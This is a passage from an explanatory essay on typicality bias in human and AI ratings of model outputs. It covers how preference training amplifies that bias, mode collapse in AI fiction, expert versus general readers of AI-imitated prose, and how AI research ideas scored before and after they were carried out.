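When one answer was a standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high as when the two were equally typical, which is a chance of about 59% rather than 50%. The researchers then checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models, and the preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This check is weaker because most of these datasets had no separate correctness scores and the preferences in one came from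 GPT-4 rather than people.

Two answers with the same correctness score can differ in other ways that matter. Suppose Amina, the rater from the earlier example, reads two correct explanations, a tidy one about how to pair odd numbers and a rambling one about dots. She could reasonably find the tidy one more helpful, and a base model would probably assign it a higher probability. The study would then count her preference for clear writing as typicality bias.

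The correctness scores could also hide some bias. If Amina doubts the dots and takes a point off their correctness, the study will match them with standard answers that really do contain a mistake. The dots should then get higher helpfulness scores, so a tie would be a sign of bias even though it would look fair.

The study tests how predictable the wording is, not how novel the ideas are. If the dots were explained in textbook prose and the pairing method in a strange poem, the poem would score as less typical under the base models.

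### From a mild preference to a narrow model

Zhang and colleagues also work out what typicality bias would do to a model trained on such ratings. In their model, the reward for an answer is

reward = true quality + a × log(p),

where p is the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer and a is the weight that raters put on typicality. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. If b is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise gives each answer a new probability proportional to p × e^(reward / b). Putting the first formula into the second gives

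new probability ∝ p^(1 + a/b) × e^(true quality / b).

Suppose the starting model gives one answer 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6, and the odds after training are 4^6, or 4,096 to 1. The trained model would give the second answer about once in 4,100 times.

The algebra is correct. In this example, typicality adds 0.5 × log(4) = log(2) to the first answer's reward, which corresponds to raters choosing it two times out of three. Dividing by b = 0.1 multiplies this advantage by ten, so training doubles the odds ten times, from 4 to 4,096. Training would amplify any other preference of the same strength just as much, such as a preference for longer answers. The result also depends heavily on the penalty, since b = 0.5 would give odds of only 16 to 1.

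However, the researchers' estimate of a doesn't quite fit their formula, because they estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If both answers are 100 tokens long and the starting odds are still 4 to 1, their average log probabilities per token differ by only log(4)/100, or about 0.014. With a weight of 0.5 on that average, training would raise the odds to only about 4.3 to 1. The figure of 4,096 is right only for single-token answers.

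The bias can still do harm, because long answers often differ by much more than 0.014 per token. Starting from the raters' choices is safer. A 59% preference means odds of about 1.42, and with b = 0.1 training would multiply the starting odds by 1.42^10, or about 33. This still assumes that the reward model copies the raters exactly and that training reaches the best compromise, and probably neither is quite true.

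### Other reasons why models repeat themselves

Language models produce repetitive fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories and found that, without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random had the same name about 7% of the time. Common names included Elara and Elias. Raters may have contributed little to this repetition. The paper cites a study that traced one recurring pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data, which the model may simply have copied.

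In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the hidden markers separating a user's turn from the model's made answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at settings that make word choice more random. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training a model to imitate example answers can leave its outputs either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

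Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the lost variety by asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, the resulting outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. This shows that models can still produce unusual answers after training, but it does little to explain why they normally don't. In a separate test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers without probabilities.

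### Whether AI judges learn the same taste

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' outputs. If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had a copy of each model from every stage of training write stories for ten prompts and judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

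The writing became more predictable after training. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token to a base model from the other family than those from the untrained version, and stories from the trained Zephyr models were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of this change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. This counts against the view that raters' preferences are the main cause, at least in these two families. However, each family's stories became still more familiar to its own trained model after the preference stage, so that stage had some effect.

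When the researchers asked which story was better, the judges' answers hardly changed, and no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. Because they used only ten prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs of stories that differed most.

The researchers also checked whether each judge, when asked which text was more creative, would choose a story over the same words in random order. Both base models did so reliably, but none of the trained judges did, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All of them passed when asked which text was better. A developer who asks a small AI judge to reward creativity may therefore reward nonsense.

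These results don't contradict typicality bias in people, because the judges were AI models and the question was whether training adds a preference for the predictable, not whether a judge already has one. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) also found that AI judges sometimes chose a familiar saying or fact over an answer that followed the instructions, but it used older models and test cases selected or written to expose such mistakes.

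Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and this failure is the most useful part of their study for understanding human raters. When they made Zephyr choose its words more randomly, its stories became less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river appears on a map, and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map.

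The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are too few to settle anything, especially as the researchers had picked four of them for being extreme. Still, people who prefer predictable text may do so partly because it is more coherent, and comparing equally correct answers wouldn't necessarily remove that difference in coherence.

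### Trained writers and general readers

Raters may also respond differently to familiar writing depending on who they are. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 readers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Everyone read pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long, in which a trained writer and an AI model imitated the same famous author. Without knowing which was which, they chose the better written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style.

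In one condition, the AI models had only instructions and a few examples. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| Question and type of AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
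| Closer to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for the instructions-only condition were converted from the published odds ratios. In that condition, the trained writers chose the human excerpt between two and three times as often as the AI one. The article describes this preference as six- to eight-fold, which makes it sound larger, because its odds ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two excerpts, this gives the square of the ordinary odds.

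Nobody knew who had written what, so labels can't explain why the groups disagreed. The study doesn't test novelty, because every excerpt imitated an existing author, but it does give some evidence about predictability. Trained writers judged excerpts less favorably when detection software identified them as AI-made, while general readers did not. The density of clichés explained about 16% of this effect among the trained writers. They therefore seem to have disliked some very familiar writing, which is the reverse of typicality bias.

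Fine-tuning reduced the share of AI excerpts that the detection software caught from 97% to 3%. The trained writers then preferred the AI excerpts, so they didn't simply dislike machine writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that trained writers agreed with each other much more than general readers did. In the first condition, the agreement score for writing quality was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08, close to chance, among general readers. The general readers' 57% is therefore an average over people with very different tastes.

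The trained writers' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because this study, unlike the circus study, had no outcome, such as sales, to compare their choices with. They may have agreed because writing programmes teach a particular taste. Some of them had also written the human excerpts, though they never judged their own, so the study can't separate the effect of being an expert from the effect of being a creator.

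A developer's choice of raters could affect what kind of writing a model learns to produce. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices in the first condition would probably favour the AI excerpts, including their clichés, while one trained on the writers' choices would probably disfavour them. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't train a reward model, and the AI models they used date from 2024.

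### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts don't always mark down novel AI outputs. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to propose one project each, and had an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose projects on the same topics. An AI model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI proposals from the human ones.

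Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84 (d ≈ 0.45). They also rated the AI ideas as more exciting (5.19 versus 4.55). Feasibility and overall scores didn't differ reliably.

Reviewers who considered an idea novel tended to give it a high overall score (a correlation of 0.73), while feasibility was barely related to the overall score (0.10). This matters for the question of bias because people in the 2012 experiments were expected to favor practicality when they felt uncertain. These reviewers were judging untested proposals, yet practicality seemed to matter little to them.

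The medical researchers in Boudreau and colleagues' competition, by contrast, gave the most novel proposals lower scores. The results may differ partly because Boudreau and colleagues calculated novelty from a database, whereas Si and colleagues asked the reviewers to rate it. A reviewer who likes an idea may give it high marks for everything, including novelty, and the correlation would then be weak evidence that novelty helped. But this can't be the whole explanation, because general enthusiasm should have raised the feasibility scores too.

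The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system produced and ranked 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time can't notice this repetition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that a thousand ideas could each score as novel and still follow a handful of templates.

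In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how the ideas worked in practice by randomly assigning 43 of them to other experts. The experts spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea.

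| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and ended up lower. With only 43 projects, though, the final differences could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that reviewers had expected too much of the AI ideas, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

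The effectiveness scores resemble creative forecasting because reviewers were predicting how well the ideas would work before anyone had tried them. They overestimated the AI ideas by almost two points, judging by the later reviewers' scores. The circus managers made the opposite mistake. Some of the first reviewers seem to have given the ideas the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might not work at all.

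Novelty may not have caused the excessive optimism. The AI ideas differed from the human ones in other ways, such as including large studies with human participants, which the experts replaced with automatic tests in six projects. Excluding those six projects didn't change the conclusions. The novelty scores of the AI ideas also fell by a point, even though the central methods stayed the same. Poor results may have made the ideas look less original, or the details may have shown how ordinary the ideas were.

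These two studies come closest to showing what happens to ratings when uncertainty falls. The scores of the more novel ideas fell after reviewers saw evidence, though one might expect them to rise if doubt had been holding them down. This isn't a clean test, because the second reviewers felt less uncertain but had also seen results, many of them disappointing. The 2012 lottery varied uncertainty separately from results, but Si and colleagues didn't, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chakrabarty and colleagues varied it at all.

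### When raters think an AI made it

People may also rate a work lower because they believe an AI made it. This can look like a penalty on novelty if people tend to suspect that unusual work is machine-made. To separate the two, a researcher could give readers an ordinary poem and an unusual one of equal quality, telling a random half that an AI wrote both and the other half that a person did. If both poems lose half a point under the AI label, readers are reacting to authorship. If the unusual poem scores lower than the ordinary one under both labels, they are reacting to novelty.

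In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences with their ability to recognise AI text, without assigning labels. Ten specialists in language technology chose between human and AI versions of essays, news, summaries and other texts in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They preferred the human version about half the time. When they could easily tell which version was human, they generally preferred it. In the sets where this was harder, they chose the AI text in at least two thirds of cases.

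Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour writing by other people once they recognise it. They may be right, but the annotators also complained that the AI essays were shallow and jumped from topic to topic. These faults would make an essay easier to recognise as AI-written and less enjoyable, even for a reader who didn't care who wrote it. Ruling this out would require randomly labelling identical texts as human or AI.

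A belief about authorship may affect some judgements more than others. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with AI-revised versions and tended to prefer the revised ones, especially for clarity and excitement. They disagreed much more about which version was trustworthy or authentic. Most had guessed which text was the AI's, though without much confidence. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asks reviewers to record such guesses when they score research proposals and papers whose origin is hidden. Researchers can then compare the scores of documents that reviewers did and didn't suspect of being AI-written, although the two groups may also differ in quality.

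Most paid raters compare two AI answers and know that both are AI-made. If Amina takes a point off everything an AI writes, both the pairing method and the dots lose a point, and her choice stays the same. A dislike of text that sounds like AI would affect her choice, but it could well help the unusual answer, since stock phrases are part of what makes text sound like AI. A penalty for AI authorship is therefore more likely to distort comparisons between human and AI work than the choices between AI answers that developers use to train reward models.
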